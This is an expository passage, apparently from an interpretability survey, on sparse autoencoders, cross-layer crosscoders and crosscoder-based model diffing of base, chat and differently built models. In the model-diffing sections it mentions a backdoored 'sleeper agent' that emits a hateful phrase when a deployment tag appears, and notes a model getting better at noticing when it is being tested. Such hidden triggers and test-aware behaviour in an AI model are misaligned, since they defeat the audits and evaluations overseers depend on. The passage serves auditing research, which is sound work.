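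How well both methods work depends on the transcoder. In Gemma's first eight layers, where 70 to 88 features are active per token, descriptions were somewhat worse than in the late layers, where 13 to 41 are active. Sparsity alone doesn't make a layer easy to interpret, however. Layer 12 had only six active features per token but was the hardest to interpret from weights, because most of its features respond to very specific patterns in context.

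## Features that span several layers: matching and crosscoders (2021–2026)

Researchers usually train one sparse model per layer, and the models for neighbouring layers often contain the same feature. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked SAE features in adjacent layers by the correlation between their activations, and found that features fairly often reappear in the next layer. These duplicates clutter a circuit, because a researcher tracing a feature back through the network may pass through several copies before reaching the layer that computed it.

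*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, gives a hypothetical example in which features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream from layer $L$ onward. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. Separate SAEs for these five layers would learn features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, 13 features in all. Of the 14 causal arrows between them, ten only link a feature to its own copy in the next layer. An ideal description would have three features and two arrows, from feature 1 to feature 3 and from feature 2 to feature 3.

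### Persistence and cross-layer superposition

A feature can appear in several layers because it persists. Once a layer has added a vector to the residual stream, the vector stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the SAE for every later layer has to reconstruct it again. But neurons in several layers may also compute a feature jointly, which is called cross-layer superposition. Leaving out attention, two consecutive MLP layers turn the stream $x_0$ into

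$$x_2 = x_0 + \text{MLP}_1(x_0) + \text{MLP}_2\big(x_0 + \text{MLP}_1(x_0)\big)$$

If the second layer's neurons barely respond to the first layer's output, the last term is close to $\text{MLP}_2(x_0)$, and the two layers act almost like one layer with twice as many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues think this may be quite natural when a network has more layers than a circuit has steps.

Suppose a neuron in layer 1 fires on Polish surnames and chess terms, and a neuron in layer 2 fires on Polish surnames and chemical formulas. The layer 1 neuron responds the same way to surnames and chess terms, so a sparse model of layer 1's neurons cannot distinguish them, but one that reads both layers can identify surnames by requiring both neurons to fire.

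This kind of superposition is harder to demonstrate than persistence. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), there seems to be no published bound on how many features a group of layers can jointly hold.

### One dictionary for all layers

The simplest way to avoid duplicates is to describe every layer with the same set of directions. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, used one set for all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model from Google. They reasoned that the stream in a late layer still contains what earlier layers added, so the same directions should work for every layer. They wrote each vector as a sparse combination of these directions with non-negative coefficients.

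To see where each direction mattered, they averaged its 1,000 largest coefficients in each layer. This average rose and fell smoothly across the layers, so features seemed to develop over several layers. One direction responded to the word "left". In layer 0 its strongest examples mixed several senses of the word, but by layer 4 they all had the sense of leaving. At that layer, a classifier using only this coefficient separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, though the simple classifier only had to handle one word.

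In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to larger models. They trained a single SAE on stream vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Over many tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was usually active at only one layer, and that layer could change from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and remain active in later ones.

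To quantify this, they treated each feature's activations as a distribution over layers and measured its variance. For example, if a feature fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 10 on another, with equal strength, the variance is 0 on each token but 16 over both. Across the Pythia models, a feature's variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens.

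The result suggests that a feature's direction often changes from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues called the change in the residual stream's vectors "representation drift". They tried to correct for it with the tuned lens, which learns a linear map from each layer's vectors to those of the last layer. On single tokens, features then stayed active across somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern did not change.

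### Pairing features from separate dictionaries

Another approach keeps a separate SAE for each layer and pairs their features afterwards. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for the one-to-one pairing that makes the paired directions as close as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_i \big\lVert d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $d_i^A$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes in layer A, and $\pi$ assigns that feature a partner in layer B. Matching on the decoder directions alone worked about as well as also including the directions the features read. The method needs only the weights of the two SAEs, not any text.

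Matching does need a correction for scale, because vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth and the thresholds $\theta$ of JumpReLU features grow with them. Before matching, the group multiplied each decoder direction by its feature's threshold and divided the encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the directions reflect the size of the activations they stand for. In every layer, the correction brought the paired decoder directions closer together on that scale.

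The group tested the method on public SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using a language model to judge whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. Almost no pairs matched in the early layers, but the number rose from about layer 10, and a feature's partners stayed recognizably similar for about five layers. The early results were probably poor partly because the SAEs differed in sparsity, with an L0 of 59 in layer 3 and 125 in layer 4.

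They also tested the pairs by skipping a layer. They encoded the stream before the skipped layer, moved each activation to its partner feature and decoded the result with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 on, this raised the model's loss very little. But in a comparison at layer 20, it raised the loss more than passing on the earlier SAE's reconstruction without any pairing did. The small increase therefore mostly reflects how little a late layer changes the stream, and is weak evidence that the pairs are right.

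Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, also paired features to find where they come from. For each feature in a layer's output, they searched for the most similar decoder direction in three places: the residual stream entering the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. Several features could share a match.

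| Best match in the incoming stream | Best match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Not close | An earlier layer |
| Close | Close | An earlier layer, then modified here |
| Not close | Close | This layer |
| Not close | Not close | Unclear |

The group repeated the search layer by layer to build a graph of each feature's history. Features with similar directions tended to be active together, which supports using direction as a guide. After layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, fewer features seemed to originate in MLPs and more seemed to continue from the previous layer.

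The researchers also removed a feature's closest match from the stream, MLP output or attention output to see whether the feature switched off. It switched off more often than when they removed one of the five closest matches at random. But some effect is almost guaranteed, because if two features lie along nearly the same direction, deleting one from the stream also deletes much of the signal that activates the other, whether or not the network uses them as the same feature.

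Matching by direction fails when a feature's direction changes too much between layers. If it turns by 20 degrees per layer in the same plane, the cosine similarity is 0.94 between neighbouring layers, which is easy to match, but −0.17 after five layers, when the direction has turned by 100 degrees. Laptev and colleagues therefore matched only neighbouring layers and joined the matches into chains, but errors accumulate along a chain. If each link is right 90% of the time, a chain of five links is right about 59% of the time. Balagansky and colleagues found that chains of their pairings worked over short distances but diverged from direct pairings over longer ones.

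Matching by activation, as Balcells and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on direction. But it requires a lot of text to estimate the correlations, and it is still affected by differences between independently trained SAEs. One SAE may have a single feature for surnames while the next has separate features for Polish and English surnames, neither of which would match the single feature well. Lindsey and colleagues expected this randomness in training to make it difficult to group features afterwards.

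### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder learns the grouping during training. It has one set of activations for all layers and gives every feature a separate direction in each. In the single dictionary that Yun and colleagues trained for all layers, a feature counts as the same in two layers if it has the same direction in both. For a crosscoder, it is the same if it is active on the same text. With $a^\ell(x)$ for the network's activations at layer $\ell$, the equations are

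$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\ell}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

and the loss is

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert a^{\ell}(x) - \hat{a}^{\ell}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x) \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert$$

where $d_i^\ell$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes at layer $\ell$. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's directions because training could otherwise avoid it by making activations small and directions long.

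In a model with two-dimensional activations, a feature might point along $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 and $(0, 1)$ at layer 2. No method that compares directions would pair these, since their similarity is zero. If the activations on some token are $a^1 = (4, 0)$ and $a^2 = (0, 4)$, a crosscoder feature that reads $(0.5, 0)$ at layer 1 and $(0, 0.5)$ at layer 2 has activation $2 + 2 = 4$. It reconstructs both layers perfectly by writing $4 \cdot (1, 0)$ at layer 1 and $4 \cdot (0, 1)$ at layer 2.

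The penalty in this example is $4 \times (1 + 1) = 8$, times $\lambda$. Two separate SAE features, each with activation 4 and a direction of length 1, would have the same total penalty. Lindsey and colleagues chose to sum the lengths over layers because this lets them compare a crosscoder's loss directly with that of a set of SAEs. The sum also favours features that are specific to a few layers, because each additional layer adds its full length.

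The alternative is to treat all of a feature's directions as one long vector and use its length, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell\rVert^2}$. In the example, the penalty falls to $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$. For a feature of equal length in 16 layers, this joint norm is a quarter of the sum. It gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features, but it penalizes one wide feature less than several narrow ones, even if the network computes the narrow ones in separate steps. All the experiments in the note used the sum.

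Lawson and colleagues had started with a similar design, which joined the activations from all layers into one vector. They abandoned it because a single activation per token doesn't show at which layer a feature switches on and can't be computed until the network has run through all its layers. They also doubted that one set of features made sense for a token across all layers, since early layers mostly encode the word itself and late layers encode much of the surrounding text.

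### Which layers a feature may read

Lindsey and colleagues described versions of the crosscoder that restrict what each feature can read and write. In the basic, "acausal" version, a feature's activation can depend on layers that come after some of the layers it helps to reconstruct. This version can describe what the network represents, but it cannot stand in for the network's computation, where later layers never affect earlier ones.

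| Version | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | Every layer | Every layer |
| Weakly causal | One layer | The same layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The stream at one layer | Only what the network computes from there on, such as the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

A strictly causal crosscoder that predicts MLP outputs is a cross-layer transcoder, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues later used to trace circuits.

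The causal versions can shorten circuits considerably. Suppose feature $i$ reads the stream at layer 10 and gets most of its activation from what feature $j$ writes there. If feature $j$ reads at layer 1, the researcher can go straight back to layer 1 instead of following the same feature through nine SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that features jump over "identity operations", steps in which the network only passes a feature along. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer features removed the need for a seven-step chain of such copies.

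Skipping layers also hides intermediate computation. A crosscoder feature that reads at layer 1 and writes at layer 10 affects layer 10 directly, even if the real network rebuilds or modifies the feature in between. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the crosscoder's causal description probably differs from that of the underlying model. Adding back the reconstruction errors makes the activations at every layer exact, but it does not make the steps between them correct. Strictly causal crosscoders also cannot reproduce attention layers, because they process each token separately.

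### The 18-layer experiment

To test whether crosscoders find real structure across layers, Lindsey and colleagues trained acausal crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared them with 18 separate SAEs. They scaled the activations so that each layer contributed comparably to the loss, and used the same sparsity weight for both. They searched for the best number of features and training steps at each of several training budgets.

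With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. Many features are therefore redundant between layers, and a crosscoder can use the freed capacity to learn others. But it needs an encoder and a decoder for every layer, so training a crosscoder with a given number of features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with that many features each. The savings from shared features did not fully make up for this, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

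The comparison changes when the methods are judged by how many active features they need to describe the whole network. A feature that persists through all 18 layers counts 18 times in the combined L0 of the SAEs and once in the crosscoder's. Crosscoders had a far better trade-off between this L0 and reconstruction error. The advantage depends on counting each shared feature once, which is the relevant count for a researcher who has to examine every active feature.

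The group also measured the strength of 50 randomly sampled features at each layer, using the length of their decoder vectors. Most were strongest at one layer and weakened before and after it. Some faded abruptly, but many remained substantial in most or even all layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted a lot even where the feature remained strong, which is why matching features by direction fails.

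A feature that builds up gradually across layers may be a case of cross-layer superposition, or a single layer may compute it and the next amplify it. Decoder lengths cannot distinguish the two, and the group left that question to future circuit analysis. It also did not systematically test how interpretable the features were, though they seemed about as interpretable as SAE features.

Limiting each crosscoder feature to a window of neighbouring layers reduced the compute needed for training, but no window width was clearly the best compromise between compute and loss. The loss changed almost linearly as the window widened from one layer to all 18. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute.

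Weakly causal crosscoders used compute slightly more efficiently than acausal ones and slightly less efficiently than SAEs. They needed three to four times as many features as acausal crosscoders to reach the same performance. Most of their computation is in the decoder, and few features are active at once, so the group thought faster sparse matrix code might make them more efficient to train than SAEs.

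In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which used much smaller networks, every crosscoder reconstructed the deeper layers less accurately than the early ones.

### Before and after an MLP

A crosscoder can also show what a single MLP layer changes. Lindsey and colleagues trained one that computes its features from only the residual stream entering the layer, but reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. A transcoder reconstructs only the output.

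They then compared the length of each feature's direction before the MLP with its length in the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups. Some existed only before the MLP, some in both places, and some only in the output, which suggests that the layer computed this last group. Because the encoder reads only the input, researchers can trace the new features back to existing ones with the same dot products as in a transcoder. One new feature responded to words expressing uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features for particular words of this kind in particular contexts.

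The features found both before and after the MLP help explain the drift. Their directions in the two places were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied widely. MLP layers seem to pass on many features with their meaning largely unchanged but write them along a different direction. An SAE trained after the layer would represent such a feature with a different vector, so a researcher who matches features by direction might mistake it for a new one.

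The same architecture can also compare two networks, with activations from each in place of activations from different layers.

### How many layers drive a feature

Crosscoders can reveal features shared by several layers only if they use information from those layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) argued in *fmxcoders* that standard crosscoders largely don't. Researchers had mostly judged how widely a feature spreads by the lengths of its decoder vectors, which show which layers it writes to. Demou and colleagues also measured which layers determine whether the feature is active.

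The measure, functional coherence, starts from a simple test. For each layer $\ell$, set that layer's input to the crosscoder to zero and record the relative change in the activation of feature $i$, averaged over many tokens. Calling this change $S_i^\ell$, the coherence is

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^{\ell}}{\max_\ell S_i^{\ell}}$$

This measure is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and equals the number of layers if the feature depends equally on all of them. The group also defined norm coherence, which uses the decoder lengths in place of $S_i^\ell$.

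In the two-layer example, removing either layer's input reduces the activation from 4 to 2, a relative change of 0.5, so the functional coherence is $1/0.5 = 2$, the maximum. If the feature instead reads $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 and nothing at layer 2, its activation is still 4, and its reconstructions and loss are the same. But removing layer 1's input now switches the feature off, while removing layer 2's has no effect, so its functional coherence is 1. Its norm coherence is 2 in both cases. Because the losses are equal, training with the ordinary loss does not favor either version.

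Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models: GPT2-small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7 out of a possible 8, but the average functional coherence was about 2, so the features appeared to span nearly all the layers but depended on roughly two.

Their remedy has two parts. The encoder weights of all the layers form a three-dimensional array, with one number for each combination of stream dimension $j$, feature $i$ and layer $\ell$. A standard crosscoder learns each number separately. The group calculated them instead from smaller matrices:

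$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}\big(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell\big)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Training adjusts one matrix for each dimension, each feature and each layer. A change to $B_i$ affects feature $i$ in all the layers at once, and a change to $C_\ell$ affects all the features at that layer. The decoder has the same form.

The other part is masking. During training, the group zeroed each layer's input with 5% probability, independently for each token, but still required the crosscoder to reconstruct the original activations of every layer. With eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer's input masked.

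The two-layer example shows why this favours shared features. The feature that reads only layer 1 has activation 0 when layer 1 is missing, for a squared error of $4^2 + 4^2 = 32$, and has no error when layer 2 is missing. The feature that reads both layers has activation 2 in either case, for an error of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. When each layer is missing equally often, the shared feature has half the average error.

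Neither part was enough by itself. With factorized weights alone, functional coherence stayed at about 2, and adding masking roughly doubled it. The factorized crosscoders also had 25 to 50% lower mean squared reconstruction error than standard crosscoders with about as many parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, their error was still higher than that of separate SAEs. The group then tested how well features identify the category of a text, such as its topic or programming language. The table gives average F1 scores over six such tasks, in percent.

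| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders did worse than SAEs on three of the four models, while both new versions did better than SAEs on all four. The version without masking scored highest, but it did not increase functional coherence. The improvement on these tasks therefore comes from the factorized weights, and reading from more layers seems to reduce accuracy somewhat.

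The content of the features is better evidence of coherence. In the masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, features with a functional coherence near 7 responded to US states and cities, verbs of advocacy or words for supernatural beings. Those with a coherence of 1 responded to digits, closing brackets or fragments of words. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, classified between 128 and 405 features of each standard crosscoder as having a shared meaning, compared with 1,195 to 3,319 for the masked and factorized version. The group cautioned that the judge is not always reliable at separating meaning from surface patterns. The comparison also left out the version without masking, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reading from more layers.

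A functional coherence of 1 can be acceptable. Every feature of a weakly causal crosscoder has this value by design, because each feature reads only one layer. If a feature persists in the stream, reading it once is enough. The stream also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so even a feature that several layers compute jointly may be readable at the last of them. The low scores still show that decoder lengths alone are poor evidence that a crosscoder combines information from many layers.

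It is unclear how far the result applies to Anthropic's crosscoders. Demou and colleagues limited the number of active features with BatchTopK and trained on reconstruction error alone, whereas the Anthropic loss penalized each feature's decoder length in every layer. That may be why decoder lengths were nearly even across layers in Demou and colleagues' crosscoders but usually had a peak in the 18-layer experiment. They also trained only one crosscoder of each kind per model, with a single dictionary size, and did not test the method over a network's full depth.

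## Crosscoders for comparing two models (2024–2026)

Most commercial language models start as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and become assistants through fine-tuning, a shorter stage of further training. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the first stage, so it probably changes only a small part of the network. If researchers could isolate that part, they might explain an unwanted behaviour without understanding the whole model. They call comparing models in this way "model diffing", after the software tools that show which lines changed between two versions of a program. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, a team at OpenAI first stated the problem in 2018.

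To compare two models with a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both and record the activations of one layer in each, usually the middle one. The equations are those of a crosscoder for two layers, with a model in place of each layer. Every feature therefore has a single activation but two directions, one for each model. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert}$$

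A value near 0.5 means that the feature helps to reconstruct both models about equally, so researchers call it shared. A value near 1 means that it contributes almost nothing to the base model, and a value near 0 that it contributes almost nothing to the chat model. Take three features in models with two-dimensional activations:

| Feature | Direction in base model | Direction in chat model | Lengths | $R$ | Group |
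|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | Shared |
| Refusing a request | $(0.03, 0.04)$ | $(0.57, 0.76)$ | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.95 | Chat-only |
| Rude replies | $(0, 0.9)$ | $(0.1, 0)$ | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | Base-only |

If, on some token, the surname feature has activation 2, the refusal feature has activation 3 and the last feature is off, the crosscoder reconstructs the base model's activation as $(1.29, 1.72)$ and the chat model's as $(3.31, 3.48)$. The refusal feature adds a vector of length 0.15 to the base model's reconstruction and one of length 2.85 to the chat model's. Researchers also compare the two directions of each shared feature, since a large angle between them could mean that the models use the same concept differently.

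### First results

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 features exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some base-only features responded to conversations unlike those that Claude learns to have. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, and most exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. Almost all shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand did not, and the researchers suspected that these represent existing concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

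The models need not be related. The group also trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, and sorted the features by the layers and models in which their directions were long. The early layers of all three models shared many features, as did the late layers. But the middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. This suggests that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models get larger, though the analysis was very preliminary.

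A later open replication used a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and found the same three groups. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) counted 14,652 shared, 265 chat-only and 98 base-only features in that crosscoder.

### Why exclusive features are dense

Researchers most want to interpret the exclusive features, but these turned out to be the hardest to interpret. In a preliminary Anthropic note from 2025, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many fired on apparently unrelated texts.

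To find out why, the group generated artificial activations for two imaginary models, so they knew which features were shared. With 4,096 crosscoder features for 450 real ones, exclusive and shared features were equally dense. When they raised the number of real features to 700 and cut the crosscoder to 1,024, the exclusive features became denser. The group attributed this to features competing for limited places in the crosscoder. Suppose that, for each model a feature helps to reconstruct, it reduces the squared error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2. A shared feature then lowers the loss by $2 \times (5 - 2) = 6$ whenever it is active, and an exclusive one by 3. If the crosscoder can hold only one of them, training favours the shared feature unless the exclusive one is active at least twice as often. An exclusive feature could fire that often by responding to several unrelated contexts. Real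 models probably contain far more features than any current crosscoder can hold, so the competition would be severe.

To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as "designated shared features", which must have identical directions in both models and have a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. These features can therefore be active often and represent much of what the models have in common, leaving less of it for the other features to represent. With this change, the exclusive features were active less often and were easier to interpret. In a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned assistant, most of them related to using tools or to chatbot behaviour.

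The group also compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to repeat a hateful phrase when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. The researchers already knew about the changes in both tests, so it is less clear how well the method would reveal an unexpected one.

It remained unclear why Anthropic's comparisons consistently gave nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, with or without designated shared features. This did not happen with the artificial data or in the open replication. When the group removed chat transcripts from the training text, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20% but remained equal for the two models. The group thought part of the explanation might be that the two models use the same concept in slightly different ways.

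### Two artifacts of the L1 penalty

Minder and colleagues argued that the L1 penalty can give a feature a length of zero in the base model even when that model represents it, and they described two ways this happens.

The first is complete shrinkage. As in an SAE, the L1 penalty lowers every contribution by $\lambda/2$. Suppose a concept has strength 10 in the chat model and 3 in the base model, and $\lambda = 6$. The best contribution is then $10 - 3 = 7$ in the chat model and $3 - 3 = 0$ in the base model, so the feature's base decoder vector has norm zero and its relative decoder norm is 1. The concept looks exclusive to the chat model, and the part of the base model's activation it should explain is left in the reconstruction error.

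The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. These two features have the same total penalty as a single shared feature, just as a feature spanning two layers has the same penalty as two separate SAE features. They also give the same reconstruction, so the loss is the same either way.

The split can even reduce the number of features needed. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction and activate it on requests for violence, but only the chat model activates it on insults and only the base model on rude jokes. An ideal crosscoder would have a shared feature for violence, a chat-only one for insults and a base-only one for rude jokes. With the L1 penalty, a crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two features, one for all of the chat model's refusal activations and one for all of the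 base model's. The "chat-only" feature then also fires on requests for violence.

The group found 109 such pairs in its own L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Each pair had a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, however, the two features mostly fired on different texts. Some of these pairs may reflect a real difference between the models, where both encode a concept the same way but use it in different situations.

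### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To tell real exclusive features from artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature's direction in the chat model and asks how much of that direction the base model also contains, on the texts where the feature fires. For each model, the researcher finds the scale $\beta$ that best fits the feature's contribution to a target $y$:

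$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\lVert \beta\, f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - y(x) \big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature's activation. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the direction is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

The group computed the ratio for two choices of $y$. To detect shrinkage, it set $y$ to the part of the activation that the crosscoder's other features leave unexplained. In the shrinkage example, this is 3 in the base model and 10 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3. To detect decoupling, it set $y$ to the crosscoder's full reconstruction. If a concept that is equally strong in both models has split in two, the base-only feature adds it to the base reconstruction at full strength, so the ratio is 1. The group accepted a feature as chat-specific only if the first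 ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5, which excludes both of these examples.

BatchTopK should avoid both problems because it limits the number of active features and does not penalize decoder length. A concept's weak presence in the base model would no longer shrink to zero, and splitting a concept into two features would use up two active features where a shared feature uses one. To test this, the group trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100, and repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table shows how many features seemed exclusive to the fine-tuned model based on decoder length, and what share of those were false according to latent scaling (a ratio above 0.6).

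| Fine-tuned model and its starting point | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and base | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat and base | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat and base | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical and chat | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none found |
| Qwen 1.5B, two stages of reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none found |

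In every pair, at least half of the L1 crosscoders' exclusive features were false or nearly false. The BatchTopK crosscoders made few such errors, but they found no exclusive features on the two narrower kinds of fine-tuning. The group therefore made a second comparison without a cutoff for decoder norm. On Gemma, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, matching the number of chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder. Of these, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 chat-only features.

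The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were also easier to understand. One fires when a user states something false, another fires on questions about the model's own experiences, and several fire on different grounds for refusal. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, an informal account of the project, most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features had looked like noise.

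BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is selected before one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder's group tried choosing the active features separately for each model, which removes this bias. This produced more chat-only features, but more of them were cases of decoupling, so the number that passed the test did not rise.

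### From exclusive features to behaviour

Even a feature that passes latent scaling shows only that the two models' activations differ. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left open whether such features reflect a difference in how the models compute or a more superficial difference in what they represent. Researchers usually test this by changing the features and observing how the output changes.

Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features to its activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. On 512 conversations, they computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Reductions in KL divergence are relative to passing on the base model's activations unchanged.

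Adding all the features of either crosscoder reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens scored. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more exclusive half of the 3,176 top features reduced the divergence on those nine tokens by 50%, and the less exclusive half by only 6%. Relative decoder norm therefore identified the features that reduced the divergence most in that crosscoder. It failed to do so in the L1 crosscoder, where the features with the highest norms did no better than those with lower norms, or did worse. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead gave nearly the same result as BatchTopK.

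Over full responses, adding the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than adding these features did, so the crosscoders missed at least as much of the chat behaviour as they captured. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone reduced the divergence as much as adding the more exclusive half of the features did, or slightly more.

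The group also added single features to the chat model's activations on a harmless question about making cheese. Adding a feature for harmful requests made the model first refuse on safety grounds, and adding one for stereotypes made it first object to stereotyping. Both times it went on to answer the question, so the features influence refusal but do not fully control it.

### Models with different architectures

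All these comparisons involve a model and its own fine-tuned version. They are also useful during training. For example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at noticing that it was being tested. Another Anthropic method, stage-wise diffing, fine-tunes an SAE on the activations and texts of different models and looks at how its features change. But a newly released model often has a new architecture, so there is no earlier version to compare it with.

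Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model that shares Qwen's architecture. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match corresponding stretches of text.

They also introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides its features into a shared set and a set for each model. A feature in the Llama set reads and writes only Llama's activations. Its direction in Qwen is fixed at zero, so training cannot turn it into a shared feature. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model, the dedicated feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when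 it had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where overlooking a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

Because the zero is built in, decoder length says nothing about whether these features are really exclusive. The researchers therefore tested them another way:

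1. Train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to translate the feature's direction into the second model.
3. Add the original direction to the first model and the translated one to the second, and let both answer the same general prompts.
4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

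A score of 5 means that the effect did not carry over. The dedicated features scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared features from the two designs scored almost the same. A shared feature could also score high if the linear map translates its direction badly, so a high score is weaker evidence of exclusivity than it seems.

Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers did not have to specify any of these subjects in advance. Adding or subtracting the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored answers on topics that are sensitive in China, and the copyright feature switched the refusals on and off. The standard crosscoder found only a single, less exclusive version of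 the Communist Party feature.

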